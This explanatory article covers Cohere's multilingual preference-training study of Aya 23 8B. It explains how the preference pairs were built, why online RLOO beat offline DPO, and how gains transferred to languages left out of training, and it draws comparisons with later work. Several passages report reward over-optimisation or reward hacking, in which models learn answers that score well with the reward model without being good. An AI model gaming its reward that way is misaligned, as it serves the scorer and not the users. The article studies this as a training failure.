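# Preference training in many languages: the Aya study "RLHF Can Speak Many Languages"

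## What did the study set out to test, and how was its preference data made?

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which developers train the model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Most research on it has used English and, to a smaller extent, Chinese. In July 2024, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues at the company Cohere and its research arm, Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), published *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, a study of preference training in 23 languages at once. They started from Aya 23 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Cohere had built for those languages, and varied the number of languages in the data, the amount of data and the training method.

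### Pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns grammar and facts by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Preference training comes last and uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and one as worse (the rejected answer).

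*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the training sequence that much later work followed. People wrote examples of good answers, then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

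Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For a chosen answer *y*c and a rejected answer *y*r, the usual training loss is

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*c) − *r*(*x*, *y*r) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69; if the chosen answer leads by two points, it falls to 0.13. Only the gap between the scores matters, and their absolute level carries no meaning.

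The study used DPO (direct preference optimization) for offline training, which learns from a stored set of preference pairs. For online training, in which the model writes new answers as it trains and a reward model scores them, it used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). A reward model from Cohere judged the answers for both methods, so the "human feedback" in the paper's title is indirect.

### Why earlier attempts had disappointed

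The main precedent was *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 158,000 English instructions with answers, most of them machine-generated, and had ChatGPT translate them into 26 languages. It then tuned a separate model for each language, starting from BLOOM for all 26 and from LLaMA for the 14 it supported. Both base models had about 7 billion parameters. Each model learned from translated instructions and answers, then wrote several answers to each of 42,000 further instructions. ChatGPT translated these answers back into English and ranked the English versions. *Okapi* used the rankings to train a reward model for each language, then used that reward model for reinforcement learning on another 64,000 instructions.

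In the team's own tests, this helped a little. Compared with instruction tuning, RLHF raised BLOOM's average score from 28.4% to 30.0% on ARC, which has school science questions, and from 37.7% to 39.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On MMLU, which covers professional and academic knowledge, the score rose from 26.6% to 26.9%, still below the untuned model's 27.1%. Random guessing gives about 25% on such tests. The languages with the least text on the web gained the least.

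Later models without preference training did better than Okapi's. *Aya Model* (2024), the report on Cohere's earlier model for 101 languages, compares them on translated MMLU questions. Okapi's best models averaged 28.8%, two instruction-tuned models called mT0x and mT0 reached 30.8% and 31.5%, and Aya reached 37.3%. (The report's text gives Aya's relative lead over Okapi as 25.1%, but the averages in its table imply 29.5%.) The three models that scored higher were built on mT5, a different base model with 13 billion parameters, and were tested with five worked examples in the prompt, while Okapi's had 25. The comparison therefore shows that Okapi's models were weak, but not that their preference training was the cause, and that training had improved them on average.

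Dang and colleagues asked whether the methods or the data were to blame for the poor record, and they suspected the data. The methods were a plausible cause because reinforcement learning on a reward model is often unstable, and mixing languages could make this worse, since training in one language can harm another. But good preference data also hardly existed outside English, and translation introduces translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text.

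Okapi's preference data was only partly translated from English, although *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* describes it as translated. The prompts and the answers used for instruction tuning were translated, but the models generated the ranked answers in the target language. ChatGPT then compared English translations of those answers, which could have hidden clumsy Hindi or Ukrainian. Okapi may well have had a translation problem, then, but partly in how its answers were judged. The experiments in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still draw their preference pairs from Okapi.

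Aya 23 8B suited the question because it had gone through pretraining and instruction tuning but not preference training, so any change after preference training would be the effect of that training. Popular models of similar size, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-1.1-7B-it, had already had preference training from their developers. *Aya 23* describes how Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues combined a strong pretrained model with the Aya collection, Cohere's multilingual set of instructions and answers. The paper presents the model as an experiment in depth versus breadth, covering 23 languages instead of its predecessor's 101 so that each gets more of the model's capacity.

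### How the pairs were made

Dang and colleagues started with about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. They translated the prompts into the other 22 languages with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model from Meta. They then collected one answer to each prompt from each of two Cohere models. Command, which works mainly in English, answered the English prompts, and its answers were machine-translated into the other languages. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered the translated prompts directly in their own languages. Cohere's reward model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score was used as the chosen answer.

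In an invented example, someone asks in English for a polite note to a neighbour who plays loud music at night, and NLLB translates the request into Turkish. Command answers the English request with a note that includes "I would appreciate it if you could keep the music down after ten." A literal machine translation of that sentence might be *Saat ondan sonra müziği aşağıda tutabilirseniz takdir ederim*. A Turkish reader can work out the intention, but *müziği aşağıda tutabilirseniz* means "if you could hold the music in a lower place", and *takdir ederim* is a stiff copy of "I would appreciate it". Command R+ answers the Turkish request and writes *Saat ondan sonra müziğin sesini biraz kısabilir misiniz?*, an ordinary way to ask someone to turn the sound down a little. If the reward model scores this second note higher, the Turkish prompt is stored with Command R+'s note as the chosen answer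 and the translated note as the rejected one.

This pipeline deliberately puts translationese on the rejected side, so that training pushes the model away from it. Earlier pipelines had tolerated it. Using two models also gives more varied answers than translating a finished English pair would. Cohere's terms of use are an obstacle to repeating the work, because they forbid training on the output of its models. The team worked under a special exception.

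From this material the team assembled four training mixtures.

| Mixture | Languages | Prompts per language | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN-1 | English | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| ML-5 | English, German, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| ML-23 | all 23 | about 2,200 | 50,000 |
| ML-23* | all 23 | 10,000 | 230,000 |

EN-1 represents the usual practice of training on English alone. ML-5 leaves 18 of Aya 23's languages out of the preference data, so the team could measure whether those improve as well. ML-23 includes every language but keeps the total at 50,000 prompts, so each language gets fewer. ML-23* restores 10,000 prompts per language, which lets the team separate the effect of more data from the effect of more languages. The ML-5 languages come from a range of families, but all five use the Latin script according to the paper's list of languages, although the team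 describes them as covering a range of scripts too.

### Two checks on the labels

The reward model ranked the translated answer as the worse one in 91% of cases. The team also compared the reward model's rankings with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model later used as the judge in the evaluation. For each language, they had both rank 512 answers that Command and Command R+ had written to prompts from Dolly, a public set of instructions. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 87.3% of rankings on average across the 23 languages. Among the five languages for which the paper gives separate figures, agreement was lowest in Turkish (84.4%) and highest in Portuguese (91.0%), with English at 87.9%.

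These figures show that the reward model did not fail outside English, but they are weaker evidence that it could make fine judgements. If GPT-4 Turbo also favoured the untranslated answer 91% of the time, the two models would agree on about 84% of pairs even if their judgements had nothing else in common. This calculation is only an illustration, because the study does not report GPT-4 Turbo's rate and the Dolly answers are a separate sample from the training pairs. But it shows how agreement can be high when one side of each pair is easy to spot. The English figure does not have this problem because English answers involve no translation. Agreement between two models also does not establish that they agree with people. In the evaluation of the earlier *Aya Model*, GPT-4 matched human annotators on 70% to 77% of comparisons, roughly as often as the annotators matched each other.

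### What the pairs can teach

Outside English, the translated answer was the rejected one in 91% of pairs, and every translated answer was written by Command, the weaker of the two models in these languages. A model trained on these pairs could satisfy the objective largely by learning to avoid text that sounds translated, whatever the answer contains. Only the remaining 9% of pairs, where the translated answer won, directly reward content over fluency. If the rate is even across languages, ML-5 has about 3,600 of them among its 40,000 non-English pairs.

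This may not be a serious fault. Fluent Turkish is useful to a Turkish user, and the starting model probably had translationese to unlearn, because the Aya collection includes a good deal of translated text. Annotators of the 101-language Aya had complained of grammar mistakes and odd word choices, which its developers attributed partly to translation errors in the training data. Command's answers may also have been less complete or less accurate than those of Command R+, in which case the pairs taught both content and style. The data cannot separate the two. Pairing Command R+'s answer with the same answer translated into English and back would isolate style, and pairing two untranslated answers of different quality would isolate content.

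The English pairs contain two original English answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one, so a model can't learn anything about translation from them. Moving from EN-1 to ML-5 therefore changes both the number of languages and the kind of contrast in four-fifths of the pairs. If DPO does better on ML-5, either change could be the reason.

Translation also affects the prompts. NLLB translated every non-English prompt from English, possibly introducing errors or foreign phrasing, and Command R+ answered the translated version. A Turkish pair, for example, contains a fluent Turkish answer to a question that someone first asked in English. The prompts still reflect the interests of the people who used ShareGPT.

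The study's largest gap is that it never directly tests the team's hypothesis that translated preference data had held earlier work back. The direct test would be to train Aya 23 8B twice, once on the new pairs and once on ordinary English pairs translated into the same languages. The study improves on Okapi's results, but it also uses a different base model, a different judge and joint training in all languages, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from the new pairs.

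The online runs don't help settle this either. RLOO uses the data set's prompts and the same reward model, but it trains on answers that Aya 23 writes during training, not on the contrasted answers from Command and Command R+. Its results can therefore show that preference training works in many languages at once, which answers half of the team's question, but only the DPO runs test the pairs.

### Two later ways to get the data

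Later researchers have avoided some of these problems, most directly by asking people to judge the answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released 40,476 pairs with human judgements, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. The prompts for the non-English pairs also come from ShareGPT, but the team at Nvidia sampled conversations by language, so it didn't have to translate English ones. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five annotators fluent in the language then compared the answers on a six-step scale, and were told to mark down any answer in the wrong language. The team kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even these differed widely. After this filtering, agreement (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was high, at 0.857 for the non-English pairs and 0.890 for the whole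 set.

A reward model trained only on the multilingual pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can identify the better answer. One trained on the English pairs scored 79.9%, and the best earlier model scored about 70%. The multilingual model's advantage came from the hard cases, in which the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. When the test's designers had padded the worse answer, the English-trained model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. This is some evidence that training on these pairs makes a model less influenced by style, and Cohere's pairs come with no such evidence. However, RM-Bench is in English, so it doesn't measure how well the model judges Korean or Polish, and the English-trained model scored higher on a second test, JudgeBench, by 73.7% to 69.4%. The human-annotated pairs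 also cover fewer languages than Cohere's synthetic data. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part, and nine of Aya 23's non-English languages are missing, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

The other route needs no annotators and no outside model to write answers. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had a model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language, then scored them with a reward model built on a multilingual base but trained on preferences only in English. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's mean became the rejected one. If the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the rejected answer is the one nearest to 6. Earlier work in English had found that this moderate gap trains better than using the lowest-scoring answer. Because the same model writes both answers,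 the chosen answer can't be identified by who wrote it or whether it was translated, although the prompts are still machine translations from English.

The team applied DPO to such pairs in English and six other European languages, using EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B (a later, smaller member of the Aya family). They trained each model on single languages and on all seven together, which gave 14 results per model on a collection of structured tests. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of the 14, by at most 3.6 points. For aya-3B, the paper's text reports gains in 11, but its table shows only seven, all below one point. Gains in open-ended answers were clearer. With one model as judge, both tuned models beat their own starting points in all seven languages, with win rates between 54% and 66%. With a second judge, EuroLLM-9B again beat its starting point in all seven, but aya-3B was slightly behind its own in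 Danish and English. Instruction tuning on the translated data lowered scores almost everywhere, by up to 11.3 points.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on answers written by aya-3B. The largest gain shrank to 1.7 points, and many differences were close to zero or negative. They conclude that a model learns best from comparisons between its own answers, though aya-3B is also the weaker of the two models, so the quality of its answers may have contributed. Aya 23 8B wrote none of the answers in Cohere's preference pairs, so if that conclusion is right, the DPO runs started at a disadvantage unrelated to translation.

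## Did online training work better than offline training, and why?

Online training worked better than offline training on average across the 23 languages. RLOO, the online method, beat DPO, the offline one, with all four training mixtures, and its lead was widest on summaries. The cause is harder to establish because the runs differed in other ways besides whether they used stored or newly generated answers.

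### One objective, two methods

Both methods pursue the same objective. Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) for the probability under the starting model, here Aya 23. Training should maximize the average, over prompts and over the answers the model writes, of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

where *r* is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much drift costs. Without the penalty, a model chasing a high score starts to write incoherent text.

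DPO gets rid of the reward model during training by a piece of algebra, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out. For the model that maximizes the objective, the score equals β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) plus a term that sums over every possible answer. Nobody can compute that sum, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Putting this expression into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer *y*c and a rejected answer *y*r:

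−log σ( β log[ π(*y*c|*x*) / π₀(*y*c|*x*) ] − β log[ π(*y*r|*x*) / π₀(*y*r|*x*) ] )

In the study, β was 0.5 for DPO. Both log-ratios start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.693. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to +0.4, making that answer about 1.5 times as probable as at the start, and lowers the rejected answer's to −0.6, making it a little over half as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 1.0, which β halves to 0.5, so the loss falls to −ln σ(0.5) = 0.474. Log-ratios of −0.2 and −1.2 have the same gap and give the same loss, so DPO can reduce its loss while making both answers less likely.

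For each prompt, RLOO takes *k* fresh answers with their scores and estimates the direction in which to change the model's parameters as

(1/*k*) Σ*i* [ *R*(*x*, *y*i) − (1/(*k*−1)) Σ*j*≠*i* *R*(*x*, *y*j) ] ∇ log π(*y*i|*x*)

Here *R* is the score minus the drift penalty, and ∇ log π(*y*i|*x*) is the change in parameters that makes answer *y*i more probable. The bracket subtracts the average score of the other answers, hence the name "leave-one-out". Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above that average and less likely if it scores below. Subtracting the average also makes training more stable, without the extra network that PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard method, needs to predict scores.

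The team used *k* = 2. Without the penalty, two answers that score 0.8 and 0.2 get weights of +0.6 and −0.6, which the factor 1/*k* halves. If both score 0.8, their weights are zero and the pair doesn't change the model.

With two answers, RLOO works much like DPO, pushing one answer up and the other down by equal amounts. RLOO pushes harder when the scores are further apart, while DPO ignores the size of the gap and pushes less as the model learns to tell the two answers apart. The larger difference is that only RLOO trained on Aya 23's own answers.

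### The results

To test open-ended answers, Dang and colleagues used 200 held-out prompts per language from Dolly, chosen by the data set's curators to avoid references to particular cultures or places. Professional annotators had corrected the machine translations in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4 Turbo received two answers in random order, wrote one sentence comparing them, and then named a winner or a tie. Dang and colleagues instructed it to look for an answer in the right language that met the request, made sense and read fluently. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the models' summaries of texts from XLSum, a public data set that covers 15 of the 23 languages.

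This table compares each trained model with the original Aya 23 8B. Ties account for the remaining percentage.

| Method | Mixture | Dolly win % | Dolly loss % | Margin | XLSum win % | XLSum loss % | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | EN-1 | 43.3 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 52.5 | 41.6 | 10.9 |
| DPO | ML-5 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 4.7 | 50.5 | 43.4 | 7.1 |
| DPO | ML-23 | 47.0 | 37.1 | 9.9 | 53.0 | 40.9 | 12.1 |
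| DPO | ML-23* | 50.2 | 39.0 | 11.2 | 56.7 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
| RLOO | EN-1 | 46.4 | 38.9 | 7.5 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 22.2 |
| RLOO | ML-5 | 54.4 | 35.8 | 18.6 | 65.1 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| RLOO | ML-23 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 70.7 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RLOO | ML-23* | 53.4 | 37.0 | 16.4 | 68.9 | 26.7 | 42.2 |

Every run improved on Aya 23, including those with win rates below 50%. On Dolly, the best RLOO run won 54.4% of comparisons and the best DPO run won 50.2%. (The paper's text once gives 54.0% for the RLOO run, but its tables show 54.4%.) The paper's headline gap of 10.6 points is between the two ML-5 runs, where DPO did poorly. The gap between the best run of each method is 4.2 points on Dolly and 14 on summaries.

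Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 200 prompts in each of 23 languages, the standard error of an average Dolly margin is about 1.4 points, and probably more because the prompts are translations of one another. RLOO's margins on the three multilingual mixtures range from 16.0 to 18.6, so the mixtures are hard to rank. Its 13.9-point advantage over DPO on ML-5 is far too large to dismiss as chance.

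The team also had GPT-4 Turbo compare RLOO and DPO models directly, for each mixture.

| Mixture | English: RLOO wins % | English: DPO wins % | 23 languages: RLOO wins % | 23 languages: DPO wins % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN-1 | 37.5 | 46.5 | 44.2 | 40.3 |
| ML-5 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 38.8 |
| ML-23 | 51.0 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 41.3 |
| ML-23* | 50.0 | 35.0 | 47.4 | 41.1 |

DPO beat RLOO in one case, although the paper's caption describes RLOO as consistently better. After English-only training, DPO won on English prompts by 46.5% to 37.5%. This may be because DPO had 50,000 English pairs to learn from, with many of the better answers written by a stronger model than Aya 23. It may also be noise, since the standard error of a margin on 200 prompts is over six points. Single-language figures are unreliable. For example, with the ML-23* models in English, DPO had the larger margin over Aya 23 (26.5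 points to 18.0), yet RLOO beat DPO by 15 points when the two were compared directly.

RLOO also did better than DPO against other companies' models of the time, but by a smaller margin. Before preference training, Aya 23 won 62.1% of comparisons with Gemma-1.1-7B-it, 66.6% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 69.0% with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. DPO on ML-23* raised these to 67.7%, 71.0% and 74.7%, and RLOO to 69.5%, 72.4% and 77.5%. Most of the improvement on this mixture therefore came from preference training itself rather than from doing it online.

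### Could answer length explain it?

Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer. On XLSum, summaries averaged 138 tokens (words or parts of words) for Aya 23, 234 for the best DPO model and 171 for the best RLOO model. A bias towards length would have favoured DPO, so it can't be why RLOO won.

Length could still have added to RLOO's lead over Aya 23. Dang and colleagues consider this unlikely because the two models' summaries were similar in length, but RLOO's were 24% longer, and the judge's instructions didn't mention brevity. Length probably wasn't the main cause, since the margin was 45 points. The paper doesn't give lengths for the Dolly answers.

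### Why fresh answers might matter

Dang and colleagues credit online sampling, which gives the model feedback on the answers it currently writes, including its mistakes. A stored pair may instead penalize an error the model never makes. The best test of this idea is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team at Meta started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same DPO loss and the same reward model to rank answers throughout. They varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all of them.

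On AlpacaEval, a test of English instruction following, offline DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%. Updating the model that generated the answers at every step raised it to 83.1%, and updating it every ten steps raised it to 81.6%. The pattern also held in mathematics, where a program checked the answers instead of a reward model. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training and 58.7% with online training, and it reached 58.9% with an update only every 100 steps. So training worked better with recent answers, but they didn't have to come from the latest version of the model.

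Lanchantin and colleagues also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which, like RLOO, compares each answer with a group average. It reached 75.2% on AlpacaEval and 58.1% on Math500, much closer to online DPO than to offline DPO, so the choice of formula evidently mattered less than the source of the answers.

Other work has also found an advantage for online training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites eight studies in which training on the model's own current answers beat offline training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removed the reward from the training objective and trained a model to imitate answers sampled from itself, with the aim of shortening its reasoning. Continual resampling shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy, while training on fixed data shortened it less and reduced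 accuracy considerably. The task is narrow, but the result suggests that fresh data can help even without a contrast between good and bad answers.

The main multilingual evidence against an advantage for online training is a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who compared offline and online DPO for EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks using the same reward model. Offline training gained about 0.6 points, whereas online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. They argue that online training amplifies the biases of a separate reward model. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model and saw large gains from online training, so using one doesn't always prevent gains. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, online training had 16 answers per prompt to choose from, compared with 64 for offline training, and they call the result only suggestive.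 Their offline pairs also came from EuroLLM-9B's own answers, so offline training already had one of the advantages that RLOO had in the Aya study.

### Contrast, reward scores and tuning

Dang and colleagues also mention that RLOO learns from the contrast between answers, which earlier work had found helpful. This may be a reason to prefer RLOO to simpler reinforcement learning methods, but it can't explain why RLOO would outperform DPO, which relies on contrast just as much.

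Constant access to the reward model is a more plausible explanation for online training's advantage. DPO uses one fixed label per pair, and outside English that label usually just identifies the translated answer. RLOO has the reward model compare two answers that Aya 23 wrote directly in the language, so the result is more likely to depend on their content. RLOO also uses the size of the difference between their scores. Access to the reward model helps only if its scores are good. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that labels from a weak language model worked well for offline training, but that online DPO became substantially worse when such a model replaced a dedicated reward model.

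The training settings may also have contributed. RLOO used a drift penalty of β = 0.01 and a learning rate ten times that of DPO, which used β = 0.5. The β values aren't strictly comparable, because RLOO weighs the penalty against the reward model's raw scores. Even so, the RLOO model may have moved further from Aya 23. The paper doesn't report how far either model drifted. The team says it tried penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 for both methods, but that list doesn't include the 0.01 it used for RLOO.

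The study lacks the run that would separate these explanations: DPO on pairs of Aya 23's own answers, ranked by Cohere's reward model.

### When more training made things worse

More data raised DPO's Dolly win rate from 47.0% on ML-23 to 50.2% on ML-23*, but it didn't help RLOO. RLOO's performance on ML-23* fell significantly after half an epoch (half a pass through the data), so the table shows an early checkpoint for that run. Every other run performed best at the end of its two epochs.

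Dang and colleagues tentatively attribute the degradation to over-optimization of the reward model, in which a model learns to give answers that score well without being good. They suggest that the larger mixture gave RLOO more languages and prompts in which the reward model was easy to exploit. Alternatively, the other RLOO runs may have stopped just before the same problem began. They ended after 100,000 prompts, while half an epoch of ML-23* is 115,000. The run on ML-23, which covers the same 23 languages, didn't degrade. Training on ML-23 for longer would help to settle the matter, as would a plot showing whether the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts got worse.

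Later studies confirm this danger. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, answers to general instructions grew longer as the model exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, and online training on those instructions alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that reinforcement learning for translation amplified errors that the scoring models missed. They added checks on word alignment and output language to the reward. The resulting model clearly outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions.

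### Combining the two

Cohere's next open models used both kinds of training. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Expanse* that offline training followed by online training worked better than either alone. The models have 8 and 32 billion parameters and cover the same 23 languages.

The recipe begins with multilingual arbitrage, which uses several teacher models because no single one is best in every language. The team trained teachers for different groups of languages, had all of them answer each prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best answer for instruction tuning. For offline DPO, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. Unlike the earlier study's pairs, these pairs didn't deliberately set a translated answer against an untranslated one.

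The team then ran three rounds of online DPO. In each round, the latest model wrote several answers per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the team trained on the resulting pairs. Rounds beyond the third brought little improvement, required more tuning of β and sometimes led to reward hacking, which was also suspected in the RLOO run. Offline and online training together raised the 8B model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B by 7.1 points. That figure doesn't show how much each stage contributed, and part of the gain may have come from merging several models' weights, which the team also did at each iteration.

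*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training depends on what the model already generates, so it can't by itself teach good behaviour that the model rarely shows. This is a plausible reason to start offline, since answers from stronger teachers can supply examples of it. Online training can then work on the model's own mistakes.

Cohere has kept using offline methods. *Command A* (2025) describes a loss that works with stored or newly generated answers and is equivalent to RLOO when all the answers are new, but Cohere prepared the model's multilingual data for instruction tuning and offline preference training. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a newer translation model, lists DPO as one of the model's five training steps.

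### Choosing the language of the answers

RLOO in the Aya study compared answers in the same language. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) let the model answer a training question in several languages. When asked in one Japanese example where Ferragamo has its flagship store, the model answers Rome in Japanese and English, but Florence, the correct city, in French. Training only on Japanese answers would miss the correct answer the model can give in French.

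Language-routed policy optimization (LRPO) generates some answers in the question's own language and chooses languages for the rest according to topic and region. It favours languages that have earned high rewards on similar questions, while still trying others. The reward measures how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer, with a correction because similarity scores are higher for some language pairs than others. An answer in the wrong language gets no reward. GRPO then updates the model.

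The team trained three small models on 4,885 examples in 14 languages. The table gives average scores over five multilingual benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | DPO | GRPO | LRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.36 | 21.76 | 22.18 | 22.29 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.64 | 29.33 | 30.42 | 32.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.80 | 46.00 | 46.67 | 46.89 |

GRPO beat offline DPO on all three models, though by about one point at most. This supports the Aya result with different models, data and rewards. LRPO improved substantially on GRPO only for Qwen, and much of that gain came from mathematics. The gain also depended on a short round of instruction tuning that taught the model to answer in a requested language. Without that step, LRPO averaged 30.44 on Qwen, almost the same as GRPO's 30.42.

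## Does preference training in some languages improve others?

Preference training in a few languages can improve a model's responses in others, at least in languages the model could already handle. In the Aya study, RLOO clearly improved responses in languages missing from the preference data, while DPO barely improved them. This effect, called cross-lingual transfer, matters because good preference data exists for few languages.

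### Gains in unseen languages

An unseen language here is one that the preference training mixture leaves out. Aya 23 was trained on all 23 languages during pretraining and instruction tuning, so the results don't show whether preference training would help with a language that is new to the model. EN-1, the English mixture, leaves out 22 languages. ML-5, which adds German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, leaves out 18. Dang and colleagues compared the trained models with the original Aya 23 on the Dolly prompts in the unseen languages.

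| Mixture | Unseen languages | Method | Win % | Loss % | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN-1 | 22 | DPO | 42.9 | 40.9 | 2.0 |
| EN-1 | 22 | RLOO | 46.3 | 39.3 | 7.3 |
| ML-5 | 18 | DPO | 43.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| ML-5 | 18 | RLOO | 54.9 | 35.5 | 19.4 |

RLOO's win and loss rates for EN-1 differ by 7.0 points, so either one of them or the reported margin is slightly off. In the paper's table, RLOO's win rate after five-language training is 11.6 points above DPO's, but the paper's opening summary gives this lead as 8.3 points.

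The two mixtures leave out different sets of languages, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. That difference can't explain RLOO's improvement, because the 18 languages could have averaged 54.9% after English-only training only if the other four had averaged below 8%. For DPO, the other four would only have had to average about 41%, so its small rise may come entirely from the change of languages.

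RLOO did at least as well in the unseen languages as in the ones it trained on. The table and the 23-language average imply a win rate of about 52.6% for the five training languages and 54.9% for the other 18. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that leaving a language out of training hurt its results. The model may have learned habits that apply in any language, such as answering the whole request, though the study doesn't examine what changed.

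By the same calculation, DPO's margin on ML-5 was 22.0 points in English but only about 4 in the other four training languages, much the same as in the unseen ones. DPO learned little from the non-English pairs even in their own languages, which suggests that its weak result wasn't mainly a failure of transfer.

The paper reports per-language results only for ML-23\*, so it doesn't show whether Arabic, Hindi and Korean gained as much from ML-5's Latin-script languages as Spanish or Dutch did.

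### How precise are the win rates?

Each language has 200 test prompts. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. If the 23 languages were independent samples, the error of their average would be 3.5 / √23, or about 0.7 points. But the prompts are translations of one another, so a prompt that happens to suit one model probably suits it in many languages. The true error is therefore higher. With a correlation of 0.1 between languages, for example, it would be about 1.3 points.

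By this standard, the rise in RLOO's average win rate from 46.4% on EN-1 to 54.4% on ML-5 is large, but the 0.4-point gap between ML-5 and ML-23 is too small to be meaningful. Margins have roughly twice the error of win rates, so DPO's 2.0-point margin after English-only training is also compatible with no transfer. These error estimates account only for the choice of test prompts. Results might also vary between training runs, and the paper reports only one result per setting.

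### What happened to English

English makes up all of EN-1 but less than 5% of ML-23. The table shows how each model did against the original Aya 23 on English prompts.

| Mixture | English training prompts | DPO win % | DPO margin | RLOO win % | RLOO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN-1 | 50,000 | 52.0 | 18.5 | 47.5 | 9.0 |
| ML-5 | 10,000 | 50.5 | 22.0 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ML-23 | about 2,200 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
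| ML-23* | 10,000 | 57.5 | 26.5 | 53.0 | 18.0 |

When the number of English prompts fell from 50,000 to about 2,200, RLOO's English win rate rose by 5.5 points and DPO's fell by 7.5. Dang and colleagues attribute the rise to positive transfer and the fall to negative interference. Both can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every language. An adjustment that makes Turkish answers more complete can do the same for English answers, which is positive transfer, or it can overwrite something the model needed for English, which is negative interference.

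The difference between two win rates in a single language has a standard error of about 5 points, so both changes are only suggestive. The DPO figures also fit a simpler explanation, that ML-23 contains too few English pairs. ML-23\* has the same 22 other languages but 10,000 English prompts, and with it DPO's English win rate rises to 57.5%, its highest. That 13-point difference is the largest in the table and is harder to attribute to chance. If the other languages were lowering the English win rate, it should not have recovered so completely when ML-23\* added more data in those languages as well as in English.

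### Is multilingual data necessary?

Multilingual preference data was very useful, but the model also improved without it. With English prompts alone, RLOO gained a margin of 7.5 points on Dolly and 22.2 on summaries, averaged over all the languages tested. Multilingual data raised these margins to as much as 18.6 and 45.4. These results support a weaker claim than one of the paper's headline findings, that "multilingual preference data is necessary for aligning multilingual LLMs".

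The RLOO results are better evidence of that usefulness than the DPO results, because moving from EN-1 to ML-5 also changes the kind of pair that DPO learns from. RLOO doesn't use the stored answers, so the main change for it is the language of the prompts.

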